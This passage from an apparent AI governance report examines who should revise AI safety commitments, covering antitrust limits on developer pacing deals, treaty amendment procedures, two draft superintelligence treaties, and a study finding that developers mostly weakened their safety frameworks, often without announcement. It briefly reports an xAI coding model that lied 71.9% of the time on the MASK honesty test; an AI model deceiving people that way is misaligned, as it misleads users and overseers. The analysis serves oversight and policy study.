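Felstead assesses the legal risk of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if developers formally agree to pause. The risk is lower than under a formal agreement if each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, although one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products. If a statute requires the pause, the risk largely disappears,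 because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. So in the two safest versions, the power to change the rule lies with the individual developer or the legislature, rather than with the developers jointly.

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Antitrust officials have not been keen. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

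OpenAI also sees no need for a waiver for its own talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The article says the talks appear to concern safety cooperation more than a joint slowdown. This is compatible with Amodei's request, because sharing information carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. In 2014, federal officials reassured companies about exchanging technical information on cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that their statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection for pacing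 agreements in existing statutes.

So today a developer can probably warn its rivals about a dangerous failure, but it would take a serious legal risk by giving them a vote on when it may release a model.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Antitrust law does not prevent governments from making a treaty. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded. They also agreed to hold talks, which the U.S. government calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

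As announced, neither the channel nor the talks limit what either country may train or deploy, so there is no threshold or safeguard to loosen. The two governments could change how the channel works or what they report through it. Either could also report less, and the other might find it hard to tell this apart from a month without incidents.

If the talks did produce limits, the default rule for two-party treaties would let either government veto changes. Some related measures would stay outside the agreement. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which it could then tighten or relax without China's consent.

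### Deadlock, vetoes and people outside the agreement

Critics worry that a rule of joint revision would leave the parties stuck with an outdated limit. As algorithms improve, a limit of 10^26 operations protects people less each year unless the parties lower it. A country whose developers benefit from the outdated limit would have a reason to block any attempt to lower it.

Supporters can respond by requiring joint consent only for loosening a commitment. Any party could then be stricter on its own, and a group of parties could tighten the limit among themselves, much as Article 41 allows. This works well for a single numerical limit but less well when a proposal replaces one test with another that is stricter for some models and looser for others. Drafters can also create a simpler procedure for technical annexes, so that routine corrections do not need a full amendment.

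Developers can sometimes agree quickly. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed ten principles for responsible development, known as the Dumfries House Principles, after about two months of negotiation. But signing broad principles is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a release, so this is weak evidence of how fast developers could revise a limit on pace.

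A veto also lets one party block a revision to win concessions on something unrelated to AI. The usual defense is that powerful states would not join a treaty that others could change without their consent, and that a treaty without the United States or China would leave out much of frontier AI development. That is a good reason to give those two states a veto, but a poor one for giving it to all thirty parties. An agreement could instead require approval from two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China. A party that loses the vote might still withdraw, which limits what a majority can impose on it.

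People outside the agreement have no vote, although they bear much of the risk. The media scholar Dave Karpf raises this objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), questioning whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. Joint revision would make this worse if the founding companies could set rules that newcomers had to accept but could not help change.

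One remedy is to make governments parties, so that voters have some indirect influence. Treaty law offers another for countries that do not join. Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention, if the parties give an outside state a right and intend it to be permanent, they cannot take it away without that state's consent. The United States and China could, for instance, give every country a permanent right to prompt warning of a dangerous AI incident. Outsiders would still depend on the parties to grant the right.

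The parties might also agree to loosen their commitments together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and companies have colluded against the public interest on safety or pollution before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers that all found the same safeguard expensive could make a similar agreement, and a rule of joint revision would give them a procedure that made it look legitimate.

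Supporters can answer that unanimity lets a single cautious developer stop such a change. That protection is strongest when the parties' interests conflict. If all thirty would save money by dropping a safeguard, their decisions will not be independent, and the chance that they all consent could be much closer to 95% than to 21%.

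## The view that a neutral technical body should make the changes

Even parties that want a strict limit may struggle to keep it current. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow models as capable as those that needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the parties agreed on it. Supporters of a neutral technical body would therefore have the parties fix the purpose of the commitment and let experts with no stake in the outcome update the numbers, definitions and tests that go out of date.

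The parties could instead write a schedule into the treaty that cuts the limit by two-thirds every year, but a fixed schedule can't account for uneven progress. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself, close to two years of ordinary progress. Someone therefore has to look at the evidence and decide, and supporters want that person to have nothing to gain from the decision.

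### Treaties that already treat numbers differently

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a lighter procedure, called adjustment, for changing how much of a listed chemical each country may produce or consume, and by when. The parties base adjustments on assessments by panels of experts they convene. The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the vote. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it.

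Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 others vote. The developing countries could supply the 100 votes a proposal needs, but at least 21 of the other 40 must also support it. The original rule protected large users of the chemicals because it required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption. The parties replaced that rule through an amendment, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces.

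An adjustment can change only a few words of the treaty. In 1995 the parties tightened the cap on one group of chemicals by replacing "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in a formula, according to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Adding a new chemical to the lists takes a separate, slower procedure, and an amendment, such as the one made in 1997, binds each country only once that country ratifies it. Any party may also be stricter than the treaty requires.

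The shipping treaties rely on tacit acceptance, a procedure under which a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted it because the older method had failed. IMO's *Conventions* explains that amendments used to need acceptance from a set share of governments, usually two-thirds. Governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances to take effect.

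Under the 1974 version of that convention, known as SOLAS, governments adopt a change to the technical annexes in an IMO committee and then have a fixed period, normally two years, to object. Under the text on i-law, a maritime law database, they must notify the IMO's Secretary-General of any objection within that period. The change fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If too few object to block the change, the objectors do not have to apply it, but the other governments do.

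The tonnage rule lets a few countries with very large shipping registers block a change. An AI treaty that weighted objections by computing power would probably let the United States block a change on its own.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for amendments and for technical changes to its annexes. Under *Article XV*, a proposed amendment goes to a special conference if a third of the parties want to consider it. It takes effect only if a majority of all the parties vote for it, none vote against it, and all those that voted for it ratify it.

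The Director-General, who heads the organization that runs the treaty, evaluates each proposed technical change, and an Executive Council of member governments recommends accepting or rejecting it. If the council recommends acceptance and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds all parties. If any party objects, the full conference of the parties decides whether to adopt the change and whether it was technical in the first place. A few provisions cannot be changed this way, including the annex rules on challenge inspections, which one country can demand at another's sites at short notice.

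| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | What blocks a change | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties | The parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with both majorities | More than a third of the votes, or half of either group | Every party |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Governments | Governments in an IMO committee, after which silence counts as acceptance | Objections from over a third of governments, or from owners of half the world's tonnage | Every party except those that objected |
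| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | Any party | The Executive Council recommends, after which silence counts as acceptance | One objection, unless the full conference then approves the change | Every party |

Under these treaties, experts or officials prepare the evidence, but governments still decide. The treaties are therefore precedents for reducing the number of governments that must actively agree, more than for letting neutral experts decide. Two draft AI treaties go somewhat further.

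### Two draft treaties on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. Its proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those above 10^22 under supervision. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would do the expert work, led by a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years and can recall.

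The technical body updates the limits and other definitions, and either council member can veto what it does. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The agreement is less clear about routine changes. One clause has the Director-General "propose" changes, which suggests that the council must approve them. Others let the technical body make changes subject to a veto, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (May 2026) describes the procedure the same way. On that reading, if the council does nothing, a routine change stands but an emergency change lapses.

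Only the council can amend the agreement itself, by consensus of its members. The other parties may send it nonbinding recommendations. By default, a treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it, but countries joining this coalition would apparently agree in advance to follow whatever the United States and China decided. A country that disliked an amendment could leave only with a year's notice, and it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as a way to keep the agreement flexible.

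Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft uses the same limits but warns that its numbers are guesses and that its drafters are not experts in international law. Its Article III gives an International Superintelligence Agency a council of 15 governments, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by all the parties.

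The agency's secretariat proposes technical changes, and this council decides on them. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members voting. No country has a veto. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power as in MIRI's agreement.

### The unanimity clause and the 90-day clause

Amendments to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* face a much higher bar, but two rules in Article XIV are not obviously consistent. Paragraph 4 requires every party to accept an amendment, with no negative votes. Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the council recommends to all the parties counts as approved if none rejects it within 90 days.

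Paragraph 5 most naturally reads as a second way to satisfy paragraph 4. Every party must expressly agree to an amendment unless the council recommends it, in which case silence counts as agreement. Each party then still has a veto but must use it before the deadline. Alternatively, paragraph 5 might only settle the wording, leaving each party to ratify the amendment under paragraph 4. This reading fits the word "ratified" in paragraph 4 better, but it makes the deadline almost pointless, because a government that had stayed silent could still block the amendment by never ratifying it.

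Paragraph 5 closely matches the 90-day rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies only to technical changes. The drafters may have meant to limit paragraph 5 in the same way. But a council majority can already make technical changes under Article III, so the paragraph would add little if it covered only those.

On the natural reading, governments could change the purpose of the treaty by saying nothing. A country in a civil war might miss the deadline to object. Ministers might let an amendment through without asking a legislature that normally has to approve treaties. The drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence, stating either that silence counts as acceptance or that paragraph 5 covers only the annexes.

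### Lowering a limit, then changing the purpose

Suppose ninety countries have joined, including the United States and China, and tests show that a model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations can do what used to take 1.2 × 10^24. The Director-General wants to cut the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23.

Under MIRI's agreement, the Director-General can impose the new limit for 30 days if the danger is urgent. After that, it stays in force only if the United States and China both approve. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10^24, even if the other 88 countries support the new one. Under the book's treaty, the new limit stays in force if eight of the fifteen council members vote for it, or six if only ten attend, which is the minimum for a valid vote. It can therefore stay in force even if the United States and China both vote against it.

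Some years later, several governments decide they could build superintelligence safely and propose to replace the ban with a jointly supervised project. This would change the treaty's purpose, so it needs an amendment. Under MIRI's agreement, the council sends the proposal and an explanation to the other parties, and the amendment takes effect when the United States and China agree. Under the book's treaty, thirty of the ninety countries must first support considering the amendment. It then passes only if all ninety accept it or, on the natural reading of paragraph 5, if the council recommends it and no country rejects it within 90 days.

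| Decision | MIRI's agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| Keep the lower limit | The United States and China both approve | A majority of council members voting |
| Exempt a particular kind of project | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | Two-thirds of the council |
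| Change the purpose | The United States and China both agree | No country refuses |

MIRI's agreement therefore protects its purpose no better than its numerical limits, because the same two governments control both. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. But this rule also lets either government block the regular tightening of limits that would be needed as algorithms improve.

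The book's treaty makes its purpose much harder to change than its numbers, so governments that want to change the purpose have a reason to change the numbers instead. Eight council members could vote to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^27. The treaty would still ban superintelligence, but the training runs most likely to produce it would be legal. Opponents could argue that this "fundamental" revision required an amendment, but the treaty sends disputes about its implementation to the same council. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because all the parties can decide whether a change is technical.

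The exemptions in the book's treaty have a related flaw. The council needs a two-thirds vote to grant a waiver that lets a particular project, such as medical AI, exceed the limit, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone. If nine of the fifteen members supported a medical project, they could not grant it a waiver, but they could raise the limit, which would loosen the rule far more than a waiver would.

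### Whether auditors and evaluators can change a company's promises

Neutral bodies could also oversee companies' voluntary commitments. Under one proposal, governments would license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would certify AI systems. In a version that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and the licensed bodies compete to write and update the detailed rules.

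Such an organisation could change its own testing requirements without waiting for a legislature, which is much of what supporters of neutral revision want. It could not rewrite a developer's safety framework or excuse the developer from following it, but it could withhold a certificate. Competition between certifiers is also a weakness, because developers would prefer the most lenient one. The government would therefore have to revoke the licences of lax certifiers.

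Outside auditors have less power. The auditors that Illinois will require can report that a developer has violated its framework but cannot stop the developer from changing the framework. The published extracts of the White House Accord mention no power for auditors to change a company's commitments. The outside reviewers whom Anthropic's Trust approves can criticise a Risk Report but cannot amend the policy behind it.

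Embedded evaluators, such as the team that Apollo agreed to place at OpenAI, work inside a developer. The reported terms of OpenAI's agreements do not let evaluators change or waive the company's commitments.

A developer could still give evaluators real power over how a commitment applies by promising to treat a model as dangerous whenever they judge that it is. The developer would also have to put that promise in a contract or its charter, because otherwise it could delete the promise after an unwelcome judgment.

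The draft treaties would give outsiders more authority over developers. Both allow embedded auditors in organisations at high risk of doing banned research. The auditors come from a neutral agency under the book's treaty, and from the United States and China under MIRI's agreement. MIRI's agreement also requires inspectors from both countries to give written approval for every training run above 10^22 operations, and either side can refuse. The inspectors can therefore stop a developer's project, but they cannot change the rule they apply to it.

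### Technical changes with political effects

The level at which a limit on training compute is set can determine which country's companies have to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and that training gpt-oss-120B, an American model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. A limit of 4.5 × 10^24 would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 and banned gpt-oss-120B. Experts might have sound technical reasons for choosing that limit, but the United States would be unlikely to see the choice as purely technical.

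Something similar has happened in shipping. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would tighten fuel standards for large ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. It would be a new chapter in an annex to the convention on pollution from ships, and changes to that annex can be made by tacit acceptance. According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the United States threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, and governments adjourned the October 2025 meeting on its adoption without a decision.

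The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reports that an American transport official warned in February 2026 that the IMO's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". Explicit acceptance would require governments to agree actively, as they had to before tacit acceptance replaced that requirement. By December the IMO had postponed the vote until at least 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

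Using a technical procedure for a political decision can delay the decision and discredit the procedure. But tacit acceptance has worked for many ordinary safety rules, and governments sometimes make sensitive changes this way too. After a 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. A Government of Canada document shows that they used the technical route, and the parties adopted the change in 2019.

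The parties can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which numbers the technical body may change and by how much. For example, they might let it lower a training limit by up to two-thirds a year but require a vote for a larger cut or any increase. Neither AI draft sets such bounds.

### Who the experts would be

It may be hard to find experts who are both neutral and competent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, head of Amazon's lab for advanced AI, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. A technical body would probably have to recruit from this small group, and some of its staff would own shares in a developer or hope to return to one.

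The technical body could require staff hired from AI developers to sell their shares and wait before going back, though this would make hiring harder. Governments fund the body in both draft treaties, so it does not depend on fees from developers, as a private auditor often does. Governments could still capture it. Under MIRI's agreement, a Director-General hoping for a second term needs the support of both the United States and China, and may avoid changes that either would resent.

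A technical body also needs information that developers have. In both draft treaties, a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations must hand over its training code and give the agency supervised access to its data, or risk losing permission for the run. The agency can also test the finished model and use the results to revise the limits. These powers are much stronger than those of a company's embedded evaluators, who depend on an agreement with the company they are examining. They would not reveal a secret project, however. To find one, MIRI's technical body relies mainly on member states' intelligence services.

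The public does not elect these experts, although their decisions could close a research field or end a company's main project. A legislature that delegates the choice of a number can take the power back. The European Parliament can do this under the AI Act, but no parliament could do it alone under either draft treaty. Supporters of neutral revision answer that governments would choose the purpose in public and leave the experts only the means. This is a reasonable defence of a body that can change a number within fixed bounds, subject to a later vote. It is a much weaker defence of MIRI's agreement, in which most member countries would have no vote on either the numbers or the purpose.

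## Whether developers who revise alone weaken their commitments

People who want trustees, governments or neutral experts to control revision mostly suspect that developers acting alone will weaken their commitments. For a long time the evidence was a handful of well-known cases, such as Anthropic's pause pledge. *Silent Revision*, which Zhu released as a preprint in September 2026 and revised in November, is the first systematic attempt to count the changes.

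### How Zhu counted the changes

Twelve developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu collected the public versions of each framework, along with whatever the developers wrote about their revisions. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions, which gave him nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. For twelve of these pairs, he traced each commitment from one version to the next.

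The resulting list has 710 commitments. About three-quarters come from the earlier version in a pair, and the rest are new in the later version. For each earlier commitment, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

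A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording that leaves the obligation equally strong is not. Shortening a list that begins with "including" is material because such a list defines the scope, but shortening a list of examples is not. Zhu codes a commitment as weakened if a change makes it stricter in one respect and looser in another.

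He then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta used to promise not to release a high-risk model and now allows release with mitigations. It states this in its change log, so the change is announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but it told readers only that it was "adjusting the update cadence", so the change is partly announced. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with an optional clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its change log mentions this, so the change is silent. That does not mean OpenAI hid it, since anyone can find it by comparing the two documents.

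Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

He found 86 material changes between Anthropic's version 2.2 and version 3.0, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as well as silent ones, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31% (27 of 86). Only nine of the 69 commitments he traced from version 2.2 carried over without a material change.

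Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pause pledge. It had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but Zhu found no mention of this in its explanation. Anthropic also didn't tell readers that its commitments on security audits now remained only in its separate compliance document.

### What developers changed and what they announced

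Developers gave some account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Across these eight, the strict rate is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%). So for roughly a third of the changes, the developer pointed to the right part of the document but did not say what had changed there.

Excluding new commitments, 75% (70% to 80%) of the material changes across all twelve pairs weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. The table groups all three as "weaker".

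| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
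| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

In nine of the twelve pairs, most of the material changes weaken commitments, although one of the nine is an xAI revision with only one material change. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and an xAI revision of late 2025. The result does not depend on any one company, since the overall share of weakening changes stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out.

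xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so Zhu leaves it out of the silence rates. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about improvements. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings and 62% of new commitments. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, all except Anthropic's first revision. But half of those pairs contain four strengthenings or fewer, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems.

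On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Developers therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did mention. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to mislead anyone. The people who write change logs may be keener to talk about the measures they have added.

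Long explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that went unannounced. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words, but two-thirds of the changes still went unannounced on the strict reading. Accounts with more separate items tended to announce a larger share, though eight pairs are too few to be sure.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material changes, and 67% for the five since. The share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. I can't attribute either change to the law, because there are only eight revisions and they come from different companies. The largest revision in the later group, Anthropic's version 3.0, also isn't the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law.

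### What the 75% leaves out

The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments, because they have no earlier version to compare with. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes, or 55% without Meta, which supplied 57 of the additions. Counting them all as strengthenings is generous, since a new commitment may only describe something a developer "may" do. Developers loosened much of what they had already promised while making many new promises.

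The count also weights every commitment equally. Meta's revision looks like one of the better ones in the table, but the eleven commitments it weakened include the promise not to release high-risk models. Anthropic's pause pledge mattered more than most of the 26 commitments the company added in version 3.0.

Nor is a weaker commitment always a worse one. By Zhu's rules, even Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations would count as a weakening.

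The 75% figure also excludes seven of the nineteen pairs. Five are Anthropic revisions that came with a full redline, which Zhu scores as having no silent changes because readers can see every edit. They include both tightenings and loosenings, so it's hard to guess whether the missing pairs would raise or lower the total.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's model Claude coded them first, following Zhu's written rules. He then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the others. The codes from further runs of Claude differed from his on enough points that he re-examined 249 rows. Anthropic made 165 of the 392 changes behind the silence rates, so it would have been better to have another company's model, or ideally other people, code the changes too.

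The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows, their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only about 0.6, which is below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions.

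Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. This casts some doubt on the finding that weakenings are more often silent, because the gap exists only when partly announced changes count as silent. The gap remained after Zhu's re-examination, which is somewhat reassuring. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because he moved many changes from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

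The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat each change as separate evidence. One small group may have written the whole account of a revision, and that group's habits would affect every change in the account.

Some of Zhu's individual codes are debatable. Zhu codes Anthropic's original pause pledge as weakened without announcement in version 2.0, because the new text let Anthropic use interim measures when it could not implement the required safeguards immediately. Anthropic said at the time that it was maintaining its commitment. In version 2.2, it still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had, so a reader could reasonably see the change as a more detailed procedure for keeping the same promise.

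Zhu also does not compare AI developers with other industries. Banks or drug companies might describe revisions to their safety policies just as badly. He studied what developers wrote, which can differ from what they did.

### Other evidence of weakening

Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Two of the twelve developers they were scoring, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both scored lower on several criteria afterward.

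In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates".

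All five of the changes that Stelling and colleagues list for DeepMind lowered the company's score. Zhu's count of the same revision is more balanced, with 17 commitments weakened, seven strengthened and eight added. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document. They cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as proof that a developer can explain a revision properly. That is fair for the pause pledge, but Zhu's figures suggest that a developer can explain its main change well and leave many smaller ones unexplained.

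According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI, so the low grades they gave are not surprising, but their finding about pause commitments is easier to check against the companies' documents.

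The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has tracked companies' policy documents for unannounced edits since 2024. Developers do not always change the version number when they make such edits. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label, mostly to fix trivial errors. In March 2025, however, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's scope, which had covered models that match or exceed the best existing ones. A model that only matched them was no longer covered, but the document was still called version 1.1.

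The Midas Project also looks for cases in which a developer leaves a commitment's text unchanged but doesn't follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu's records show that by June 2026 xAI had removed the numerical limit from its framework. Someone who studied only the revisions would date the weakening to 2026, although xAI had already exempted at least one model from the limit in 2025.

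Gallagher gives a similar example from OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cyber capability, without clearly meeting the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, and no independent body existed to settle the disagreement before the release.

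These cases suggest that if a rule barred developers from weakening the text of their commitments, some of the pressure to weaken it would shift to how they apply it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

### A duty to list every change

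Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form readers can check against the text. Existing legal duties to explain revisions require less than this.

OpenAI's change log has twelve numbered items, more than any other account in the study, but a commentary called *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete. Zhu found 42 material changes in that revision, of which OpenAI clearly announced 18. His proposal would have required OpenAI to list the other 24 as well.

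A redline is the easiest way to meet such a duty, and Zhu says it would do so "mechanically". I think that is too generous, because a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments. When Zhu traced Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries clearly identified only three. Anthropic did not state anywhere whether the other two strengthened or weakened its commitments. To meet the duty, a developer would need to publish both the redline and a list of the material changes with the direction of each.

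The list would mainly help people who lack the time to compare versions, including journalists, legislators and new employees. It would also help auditors, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework will miss a test that the company dropped last year and report that everything is in order. The EU's AI Office already receives signatories' updates, so it could check their lists with little new information.

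Developers would still decide which changes count as material, and they would have a reason to decide in their own favor. Even coders with a detailed rulebook disagreed about some changes in Zhu's data, so a regulator would need to publish its own rules and occasionally check a developer's list of changes against them. Developers might also hide an important deletion among eighty minor entries, although requiring them to list weakenings first would help.

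The duty would not stop developers from weakening their commitments. If it had applied to version 3.0, Anthropic would have published a list of 56 weakenings and could still have adopted the policy the same day. It also would not have covered xAI's coding model or OpenAI's reading of its own framework, because neither company had changed its text. The duty would be more useful if developers had to publish the list some weeks before the change took effect, when people could still object.

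### What this says about unilateral power

There is fairly strong evidence that developers with sole control have loosened their existing commitments more often than they have tightened them. The evidence that sole control is the reason is much weaker. No group of AI developers or neutral body has yet revised a shared framework, so there is nothing to compare these results with. Most of the frameworks were also early attempts at a new kind of document, and a regulator or board of trustees might have approved many of the same corrections.

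The closest available comparison is between Anthropic, which has to consult its Trust before changing its policy, and OpenAI, which leaves the decision to management. Weakenings made up 82% and 93% of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's two large revisions, and 94% in OpenAI's. Three revisions can't settle much, but they give no sign that consultation alone makes a difference. A company that needed the consent of a body like the Trust would provide a better test, but no company in the study is known to have that requirement.

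The findings count against a common defence of unilateral revision, which is that fear of embarrassment will keep developers from weakening their commitments much. Critics can only embarrass a company over changes they notice, and the companies clearly announced only about a third of their changes. Even full publicity may not be enough. Anthropic openly announced the end of its pause pledge and was widely criticised, but it has not restored the pledge.

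## Whether slower procedures can keep up with AI

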